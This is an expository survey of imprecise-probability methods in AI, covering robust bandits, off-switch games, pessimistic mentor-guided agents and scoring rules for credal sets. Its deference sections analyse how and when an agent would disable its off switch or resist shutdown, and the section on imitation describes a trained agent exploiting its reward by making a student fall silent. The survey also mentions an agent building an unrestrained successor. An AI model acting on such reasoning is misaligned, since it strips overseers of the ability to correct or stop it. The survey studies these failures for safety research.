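Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, takes a middle course that later papers call robust bandits. A hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of possible outcomes. In every round, nature may use any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret after T rounds is

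T × V − the expected total reward,

where V is the highest lower expectation of any arm under the true hypothesis. In other words, V is the most that an agent could guarantee per round if it knew the true hypothesis but not what nature would choose.

This is an easier standard than comparison with the best arm. Suppose arm 1 pays 1 with a probability anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Arm 2 guarantees an expected 0.4 per round, so V is 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 in all of 1,000 rounds, an agent that always picks arm 2 has zero expected regret, even though it collects about 400 and would have collected about 700 from arm 1.

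Appel and Kosoy have good reason to use this standard. In some multi-step problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps, so no useful guarantee is possible.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. The agent may also consider the hypothesis that arm 1 pays with a probability of exactly 0.7. This hypothesis is true as well, and V is 0.7 under it. An agent with low regret under every true hypothesis must then earn nearly 0.7 per round. In general, such an agent earns nearly the highest V of any true hypothesis it considers. The guarantee still requires at least one hypothesis whose claims are true, even if they are incomplete, so it weakens the realizability assumption without removing it.

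Kosoy illustrates the idea with traffic lights. One road leads from a neighbourhood to a beach, another to a cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips is stable, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis can specify the average total but not the split. The agent then looks for light settings that keep waiting times low even for the worst split.

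For problems like this, Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret would then be around 100 after 10,000 rounds and around 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. The agent achieves this by being optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do under it. It picks the arm with the highest guaranteed reward under the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the evidence. If that hypothesis is too favourable, the agent will soon see this from its results.

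The result requires each credal set to consist of all the distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations. This excludes some natural hypotheses, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.4", which is an inequality. Kosoy found that agents often learn poorly from hypotheses stated as inequalities.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to multi-step tasks. For T attempts at a task with H steps, S states and A actions, they prove a bound of about H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their method may need far too much computation to be practical.

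Some methods outside infra-Bayesianism also give guarantees without realizability. Exp3, a standard method for adversarial bandits, uses no hypotheses, and its regret is measured against the best single arm in hindsight. But that regret grows with the square root of the number of arms, so Exp3 is of little use when there are very many. Robust bandits are most useful when the agent has a huge or infinite number of options and knows something about how they are related.

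### When the agent can compute its choice

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first robust bandit learner that has a regret of about √T and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computation grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. It handles linear equations like those in the traffic example, but the arms and the outcomes must each fill a ball (a disc, a solid sphere or the equivalent in more dimensions).

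The agent plays one arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has learned to expect. When a block's average falls too far outside it, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include that average. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows at most roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T.

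With blocks of fixed length, regret grows as T to the power 2/3. The improved method ends a block as soon as the results are surprising enough, which reduces regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers regret from roughly 10,000 to 1,000. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, found this improvement after Kosoy and Pathak gave it their notes. No method can beat √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have that limit.

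Small changes make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the shape formed by all the probability distributions over a finite list.
- The arms fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, that may have many faces.
- The equations multiply three unknown quantities together instead of two.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning which hypothesis is true is hard. The simplex result is the most worrying, because designers will often want to describe outcomes as a finite list. Kosoy and Pathak fairly describe their work as a small step.

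### Experiments with a trapped arm

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner in May 2026, for small problems in which the situation is the same in every round. One of their tests uses the two arms with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. However well arm 1 does, their agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees 0.4. An adversary may be setting the probabilities, so past success is no evidence about the next round.

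Aryal and colleagues compared this agent with Bayesians that were each certain of one extreme point of the allowed region. A Bayesian certain that arm 1 pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.4 always picks arm 1, and could earn 0.5 less per round than the best arm would pay. The infra-Bayesian agent can earn at most 0.3 less. However, these priors put the Bayesians at a disadvantage. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would pick arm 2, as the infra-Bayesian agent does.

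Another test allows some learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all there is to it. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but none for whether the world is risky. Here regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world:

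| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trap has a 1% chance of going off on each pull. The trapped arm would then yield 9.6 less per pull, on average, than the other arm, so both cautious agents typically pulled it once. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior kept pulling it until the trap went off or the run ended.

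In a safe world, choosing the worse arm costs 0.4 per round, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose it 99 times out of 100. It never found out that the other arm was safe, because it avoided the only arm that could have provided the evidence. By Kosoy's standard, this loss would hardly count as regret, since the worse arm offers the best guarantee as long as the world may be risky.

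The prior again matters more than the formalism. Once a Bayesian knows which arm gives a reward more often, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10q, where q is its probability that the world is risky, and the other arm at 0.3. It should therefore avoid the first arm if q is above 0.04. A Bayesian that started with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5 would have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian agent in both kinds of world. The experiment shows the advantages and disadvantages of caution, and a Bayesian can be cautious too. The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage only if its designers can't judge whether the risk is above or below a few per cent.

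### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem also involves a predictor. In the version that Aryal and colleagues used, a clear box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. Otherwise it is empty. The agent may take the closed box or both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed and the clear box adds $1 either way.

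If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box yields 10α on average and taking both yields 11 − 10α. Taking one box is therefore better if α is above 0.55, and the infra-Bayesian agent does so in those cases. However, its designers told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and its credal set played no part in its success. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and let the contents of the box depend on the policy, which a Bayesian agent could also do.

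Kosoy's proposal on AXRP is more distinctive because it covers an agent that has to learn that it is facing a predictor. The agent's credal set allows Omega to predict anything, but the hypothesis assigns infinite reward to any false prediction. The hypothesis fits everything the agent will ever observe, because Omega's predictions are always right. A false prediction can never be the worst case, so under maximin the agent plans as though Omega will be right and takes one box. In a later version, the hypothesis rules out false predictions by assigning them no distribution at all.

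The method fails for some problems. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts the money in only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing the money there. If Omega leaves the box empty, nobody tests that prediction, so it can't turn out false. The worst case is therefore an empty box, whatever the agent would have done. Kosoy replies that a decision theory need not succeed in every problem, because someone can always invent a problem that punishes a particular kind of agent. That is true in general, but this problem differs from the ordinary version only in that the agent can see the money.

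### Who picks the set

A credal set protects an agent only against the possibilities it contains. In the trap experiment, the designers built in the assumption that any trap would be in the better-paying arm. If the trap had been in the other arm, the infra-Bayesian agent would have settled on that arm and kept pulling it until it lost 1,000.

If the designers had allowed for a trap in either arm, neither arm would be safe in the worst case. The best the agent could guarantee in a single round would be an average loss of 4.5, by choosing an arm at random. The set must therefore be wide enough that its guarantee holds in the real environment, but narrow enough that the guarantee still helps the agent choose.

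Appel and Kosoy reply that in complex environments, partial hypotheses may be much easier to specify and learn than a complete model. An agent can consider many of them at once, and its regret will be low relative to the most useful true one. This is the best argument for the theory, because a designer who can't describe how people will behave may still know how a door or a motor works. But someone still has to supply a list that includes a useful true hypothesis, and Kosoy and Pathak's results suggest that agents can search such lists quickly only when the hypotheses have a very simple form.

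## Caution and deference to human correction

People can still correct an agent that has the wrong hypotheses if it lets them. An agent that maximises expected utility has a reason not to, because it can't finish its task if they switch it off. Some researchers have looked for beliefs that would make such an agent accept correction. Others have designed agents that avoid actions nobody has tried before.

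### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that wants whatever a certain human wants but is unsure what that is. It has a plan whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan without letting the human stop it, which yields U;
- propose the plan and wait, which yields U if the human agrees and 0 if the human switches the agent off;
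- switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A human who knows what the plan is worth will stop it only if it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone.

In general, the gain from waiting is

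Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan of value U go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could turn out either way. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the free evidence.

A shutdown that carries no information gives the agent no such reason. If a random fault stopped one plan in five, a plan worth 4 would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 when exposed to it, so the agent would do better to guard against the fault.

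People also make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. The surer the agent is that its plan is good, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
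| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes an agent is right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Making the agent permanently unsure of itself isn't a good solution either. In the simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how an agent can be too certain to defer or too uncertain to be useful.

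### After the agent has learned all it can

The agent in this game waits because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it might not wait if it could learn the same thing another way. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 6.8. If the agent could disable the switch and then find out exactly what the plan is worth, and doing so reduced its payoff by 0.5, it would expect 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 and would therefore disable the switch.

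Critics call the general problem fully updated deference. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent that is unsure what people want can learn about it by watching them.
2. Once it has learned all it can, a human's attempt to switch it off tells it nothing new. If it is still uncertain, it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as if it had a fixed goal.
3. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can pursue that goal later.

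This matters because the agent may learn the wrong goal. It learns through a prior about how people's behaviour reflects their values, and nobody knows how to write a prior that reliably leads to the truth. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's finding that an agent with a wrong prior about human rationality or values can resist correction even within this framework. Even an agent that knew people's values exactly could lack some fact that the human knows. Conversely, *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work showing that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

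Designers could try to keep the agent uncertain about human values by making it believe that human behaviour reveals little about them. The agent would then have no reason to wait for a human to decide whether to switch it off, because that decision would also reveal little.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls for deference that includes leaving a decision to people even when the system believes it understands the matter better than they do. The off-switch game cannot provide this, because its agent defers only while it expects to gain from doing so.

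### Learning preferences from choices

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the agent learns what the human wants. In their example, the human compares pairs of risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter. The agent starts with a Gaussian process, which is a prior over the ways the human's enjoyment might vary with the butter, and conditions it on the human's answers. It can then use a new recipe, keep the usual one, or let the human choose between them. Their main results are:

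| | Agent certain of the human's preferences | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human always chooses correctly | Deferring is never worse than deciding | Deferring is always best |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if it has the highest expected value |

One analysis of the off switch counts any failure to defer as disabling it. This is a strong reading, because an agent that follows the usual recipe without asking hasn't resisted anyone. The analysis also shows that if asking carries any penalty, an agent that is certain never defers, even to a human who never errs. People who want to keep an off switch should therefore avoid penalising the agent for asking.

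Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent received 30 noisy preferences. An agent that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. Agents that kept an approximate posterior sometimes deferred, and which of three approximations they used made little difference. The simulated humans made mistakes, so the result for the single estimate follows from the theorem, and the simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it.

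The uncertainty that makes Benavoli and colleagues' agent defer is Bayesian, with one prior and one posterior, although they presented this work at a symposium on imprecise probabilities.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider humans who can't compare some options, either because the options are too close in value to tell apart or because the human has several aims that may conflict. The conclusions hardly change. With several aims, an agent that is uncertain never finds another option clearly better than deferring to a human who chooses correctly, while an agent that is certain always finds one if the human errs. They expect the agent to defer more often when it has several utilities to learn, because these are harder to estimate. The extra deference would again come from Bayesian uncertainty.

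Incomparable options have a larger role in the sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The agent interprets this inconsistency as error, and the more errors it expects, the less reason it has to defer. This is a good argument for letting people state incomplete preferences, but the agent can learn such preferences with ordinary probabilities.

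For shutdown itself, the sequel instead proposes giving a human's instruction to shut down strict priority over every task. No amount of success at a task can then justify disobeying, however certain the agent is. Benavoli and colleagues admit that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data. Obeying can also be dangerous. *ARCHES* gives the example of a system that runs a city's electrical grid and lets one person decide to shut it down, which could kill many people.

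### Would imprecise beliefs preserve deference?

An agent with a credal set might seem to escape the problem of fully updated deference, because it always has something left to ask while its probabilities stay spread out. None of these papers tests that idea, but it is easy to work out what would happen in the earlier example. Suppose the probability that the plan is good lies anywhere from 0.5 to 0.999, and the human errs 10% of the time:

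| Option | Value if the probability is 0.5 | Value if the probability is 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −5 | 9.97 |
| Propose and wait | 3.5 | 8.99 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the agent waits. Maximality permits both waiting and acting, because each is better under some distributions in the set. To make the agent defer under maximality, a designer would have to add a rule such as "if asking is permissible, ask". Such a rule is easy to write, but the deference would then come from the rule, and the credal set would only determine when it applies.

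Learning is a more serious problem. Waiting beats acting only under distributions where the plan's probability of being good is below about 0.947. Once evidence raises the whole interval above that figure, acting is better under every distribution and the agent stops asking, as a Bayesian would. If the interval never narrows, as in belief inertia, the agent keeps asking even about plans that people have approved a thousand times. A Bayesian can also have a lasting reason to ask, for example if it expects people's preferences to keep changing.

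Imprecise beliefs about the human's error rate can even make the agent defer less. Suppose the plan has a probability of at least 0.8 of being good, but the human's error rate could be anything up to 50%. Acting is then worth at least 4, while waiting could be worth only 2, so a maximin agent acts without asking. A Bayesian agent that puts the probability at 0.8 and expects an error rate of 25% values waiting at 5 and acting at 4, so it waits.

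Incomplete preferences might help in another way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under his assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause it to be pressed. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way. A credal set can leave an agent without a preference, but only while the better option depends on which distribution in the set is used. If carrying on is better in expectation under every distribution, the agent prefers to carry on and the theorem applies again.

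Ideally, an agent's doubts would shrink for familiar decisions and remain for unfamiliar ones. Two designs for cautious agents aim at roughly this.

### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine Bayesian updating with a form of maximin. Their agent can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a program that people already trust. At each step the agent does the following:

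1. It conditions its probabilities for different models of the world on what it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of its probability, say 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.
4. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is 0, the mentor chooses the action.

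Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's models. This assumption is called realizability, and infra-Bayesianism is meant to weaken it. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

In the long run, the agent provably does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. By the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that a program of limited complexity can recognise from the agent's history, even if nobody has told the agent that the event is bad.

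The proof relies on a pessimistic copy of the true model. The copy makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can count against the copy, so its weight relative to the true model stays the same. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or hands over to the mentor.

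This partly answers the problem of fully updated deference, because the agent's restraint continues after it has almost stopped asking. The theorem also covers disabling the off switch, provided that nobody has ever done so and a suitable program could recognise the act.

But the required degree of pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

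(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the weight of the pessimistic copy relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that if the mentor acts alone for long enough first, w can become quite large. Even so, the calculations are intractable except with very simple models.

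An agent this pessimistic may also be unable to act. The forum post *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes the agent as training in a world chosen by an adversary, which must fit the data but otherwise tries to make rewards low. If the adversary has a plausible story in which each action ends badly, the agent is paralysed. The post suggests three remedies:

- Add training data in which ordinary actions turned out fine, for example by letting a mentor demonstrate them.
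- Be pessimistic only about selected questions, such as "am I telling a lie?", and neutral about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.
- Find ways to make the bad stories more complex, so that the agent can ignore them with less pessimism overall.

The post calls paralysis a graceful failure, which is true for a research assistant but not for a system that runs a city's electrical grid.

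### Caution from a single prior

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution without taking the worst case over several models. The agent has one prior over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and maximises expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent therefore expects little benefit from trying anything new and still considers a large loss possible.

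If something unprecedented happens and the agent gives probability q to a reward of −L at every step from then on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. If L is 999, a q of 0.002 lowers this bound to −1, and a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from what they do.

Here is how the two agents compare:

| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
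|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Worst case over the likeliest models | A small probability of very large losses |
| When a mentor takes over | When the mentor might do much better, or the worst case is 0 | When expected value falls to −1, and at random times |
| Performance | Eventually at least as good as one mentor, with no known rate | Competitive with the best of several mentors, with a known rate |
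| Safety | Probably never the first to cause a given event of limited complexity | Never the first to cause a given event, if L is large enough |
| Computation | Intractable in general | No computer can run it exactly |

For a given event, L must be at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit therefore doubles the minimum L. The number of steps on which a mentor may have to take over for safety grows with L. If L is 1,000, rewards count 1% less for each step of delay, and the true environment has a prior probability of 2^(−100), the theorem limits these steps to at most about 7 million on average. The actual number may be lower, but guarding against complicated disasters could require a great deal of human time.

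Ebtekar and Cohen also mention several other problems. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. The guarantee holds only if the mentors never cause a disaster themselves. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraints, and a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

Even so, this design weakens the case for maximin. A Bayesian prior yields the same kind of caution, and the safety bound no longer depends on the true environment's initial probability. The agent's beliefs alone don't make it hand over control in either design, so a programmer has to write that rule separately.

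### Staying close to a trusted human

Another approach keeps an agent's behaviour close to that of a trusted person. Developers of language models do something like this when they reward a model for good answers but penalise it for straying from an earlier version that imitates human writing. The usual penalty, KL divergence, measures how improbable the new behaviour would be under the earlier version.

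*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that penalising an agent for departing from an imitation of a trusted person can fail if the imitator is a good Bayesian. For any hypothesis about the person, there is a slightly longer one in which the person behaves the same way until some new event and then maximises reward by any means. Both fit the past equally well. If the longer hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, it has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, so the agent can switch to the reckless behaviour for a one-off penalty of about 20 bits. It then incurs almost no further penalty, however long it continues.

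This construction also made Cohen and Hutter's agent safe. Both Bayesian agents give weight to the possibility that everything changes after a new event. The pessimistic agent therefore avoids the event, while the imitator gives some probability to things the person would never do.

More data helps very little, because the agent can wait for any simple event that has never happened before. The simplest such event becomes more complex over time, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

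They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a total penalty budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), it learned to say nothing, because silence from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another model that compared transcripts judged the original teacher better than the trained one about 89% of the time. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that the imitator hadn't ruled out, but doesn't show that an agent would find a dangerous one.

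The proposed remedy uses lower probabilities. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the agent uses 0.5 and 0.3. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model is in the set, an action that the person would never take has a probability of zero, so no finite penalty budget allows it.

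This is a clear case where a lower probability gives a guarantee that the Bayesian average doesn't. The agent still needs Bayesian updating to select the set of plausible models, and realizability to ensure that the set contains the true one. If the plausible models disagree completely, every action may get a lower probability of zero, and the agent can only ask. The probability of asking eventually falls towards zero. However, nobody has found a practical way to compute these lower probabilities for a large model. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a similar guarantee with a single prior. If short programs describe its mentors and L is large enough, it never takes an action that all the mentors would rule out.

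## Whether an AI system can report its own ignorance

To ask for help when it is ignorant, an AI system has to recognise its ignorance, and people who read its stated confidence need it to be honest. There is a well-understood way to reward honest reports of single probabilities, but no equally simple method exists for ranges of probabilities. This makes it hard to train a system to report how little it knows.

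### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of q gets a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster actually believes that rain has a probability of p, it expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore does best to report 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest report is always the only best one.

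Some plausible scoring rules don't make honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event has a probability of 0.7 and reports q would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, and would do best to report 1. The logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect the best score only when they report the probabilities they believe. Developers use it to train language models to predict text, so the training rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the data.

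### Why ranges are harder to score

Now suppose a forecaster's credal set gives rain every probability from 0 to 1, and it could report that whole range. The range doesn't favour rain or dry weather, so the penalty c should be the same for both. A forecast of exactly 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whatever the weather. There are three possibilities:

- If c is below 0.25, a forecaster who believes 0.5 does better to claim total ignorance.
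- If c is above 0.25, a totally ignorant forecaster does better to report 0.5.
- If c is exactly 0.25, neither forecaster has any reason to prefer the honest report.

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) proves that no rule that scores lower and upper probabilities with a single real number is strictly proper. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a related theorem that a rule must give all forecasts the same score if an honest report is to do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the credal set.

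Philosophers have used these results against credal sets. Joyce defends them and also holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, argue that he can't hold both views. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, concludes that anyone who cares only about accuracy must deny that evidence ever requires imprecise beliefs. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, however, finds that some measures of accuracy do support imprecision when paired with certain decision rules.

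Joyce's solution is to give a credal set a set of accuracy scores, one for each member, instead of a single score. In *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that, on a natural way of comparing sets of scores, this would let someone move from doubt to confidence without new evidence. In their example, Delia gives intelligent life on other planets a probability of 0.1 but would enjoy believing in it. The range from 0 to 1 counts as no less accurate than 0.1, so she adopts the range. The range also counts as no more accurate than 0.9, so she then adopts 0.9.

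Ranges can still be tested. A tester can collect all the cases in which a system reported "0.6 to 0.8" and check whether the fraction that came true falls within that range. As with Martin's validity guarantee, a vacuous report of "0 to 1" would always pass, so the tester must also reward narrow ranges. The theorems don't determine how large that reward should be, so the tester has to choose, and a system trained on the resulting scores will learn that choice along with the facts.

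### Letting the user's decision rule set the score

Singh and colleagues get around the theorem by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7. The user will turn the reported range into one number by going some fraction w of the way from the bottom to the top, and will score that number with the Brier rule. If the forecaster knows that w is one half, reporting exactly 0.6 does as well as reporting the range. If the user instead draws w at random after seeing the report, the best number is 0.5 + 0.2w, and only reporting the honest range produces that number for every w.

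This is a clever solution, but it assumes that the forecaster already has a range and judges its prospects by whichever w the user draws. A training process has no range to start from and adjusts a network towards the reports that would have scored best on past data. If it rained on 60% of similar days, the best report for every w is 0.6 at both ends, whether there were ten such days or ten thousand. If the score were used directly as a training target, it would therefore teach a network to report no imprecision. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications to future work.

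### Networks that output sets

Engineers have mostly built the set without relying on a reward for honesty. The simplest method is to train an ensemble of networks on the same task and take the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives each answer. This measures disagreement between the networks, so it misses any mistake they all share.

Another method is a likelihood cut, which keeps every hypothesis that gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the best-fitting hypothesis gives it. Suppose a car has crossed a stretch of road k times without crashing. The best-fitting crash probability is 0, which gives this record a probability of 1, while a crash probability of r gives it a probability of (1 − r)^k. With a cut of 0.05, the upper probability of a crash is 0.26 after 10 crossings and 0.03 after 100, so the range shrinks as the evidence grows, as it should.

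Löhr and colleagues apply this to images by counting the training examples that resemble a new image, giving closer matches more weight. An image unlike anything in the training data gets a wide credal set. They trained a network on photographs from ten categories and tested whether the width of its credal sets could identify photographs from other collections. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one, and guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.931 on a similar collection and 0.980 on pictures of house numbers, compared with 0.918 and 0.972 for the best of six other credal methods. When they increasingly corrupted images of blood cells, their method's sets widened as accuracy fell, while the other methods' sets barely widened.

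They also tested the approach on a driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous squares and ends in a crash about 27% of the time, while a longer route is safe. An agent that maximised expected reward always took the short route. A second agent tried to limit its worst losses but relied on the observed crash frequency, so it took the short route as long as its data contained no crash. The agent with a credal set never crashed, however few observations it had.

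The second agent is a weak baseline because it treated "no crash so far" as a crash probability of exactly zero. Using Laplace's rule, a Bayesian who had seen ten safe crossings of each square would assign a crash probability of 1/12 to each square and about 23% to the whole route. With the same concern for worst losses, this Bayesian would probably have taken the long way round too.

Manchingal trains random-set networks to output belief functions, using targets that are also belief functions. For a picture of a cat, the target gives a belief of 1 to every set that contains "cat", which is the same as putting all the mass on "cat" alone. Any mass the network puts on larger sets is therefore a failure to match the target, and the target does not specify how much mass those sets should have when the network is uncertain. In one test, the network's uncertainty about a handwritten 3 stayed low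 when the digit was rotated by up to 30 degrees and was high beyond that. This is sensible behaviour, but the test measured uncertainty as the entropy of the network's pignistic probabilities, and an ordinary network can also report the entropy of its own probabilities.

### Evidential networks and their critics

Evidential deep learning also produces belief functions, and needs only one network. As *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) explains, the network's final layer outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. With K classes and evidence e_k for class k, let S be K plus the total evidence. Then

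mass on class k = e_k / S, and uncommitted mass = K / S.

If a patient has three possible conditions, and there are 7 units of evidence for meningitis and none for the other two, meningitis gets a mass of 0.7 and the remaining 0.3 is uncommitted. With no evidence, the uncommitted mass is 1, so the belief state is vacuous.

This evidence is a number that the network learns to output, not a count of observations, and the training data do little to determine how large it should be. Suppose 70% of the training images of some kind have label A and 30% have label B. Outputs of 7 and 3 give nearly the same average prediction as outputs of 700 and 300, so the labels barely distinguish them, and the total depends largely on how the designer set up the training.

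*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024) finds that the uncertainty evidential deep learning networks learn, which should represent missing knowledge, does not vanish even with infinite data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) identifies problems with convergence and with whether the data determine a unique answer, and concludes that the resulting measure of ignorance is relative rather than absolute.

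A defender can reply that relative uncertainty is often enough, because it can rank inputs from familiar to strange so that a person can check the strangest ones. Shen and colleagues accept that the networks can do well on practical tasks, but say they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly. Their remedy is to include uncertainty about the model itself, which takes more computation. Löhr and colleagues' method may offer another, because its counts come from real training examples. However, it still uses the network to determine which examples are similar, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

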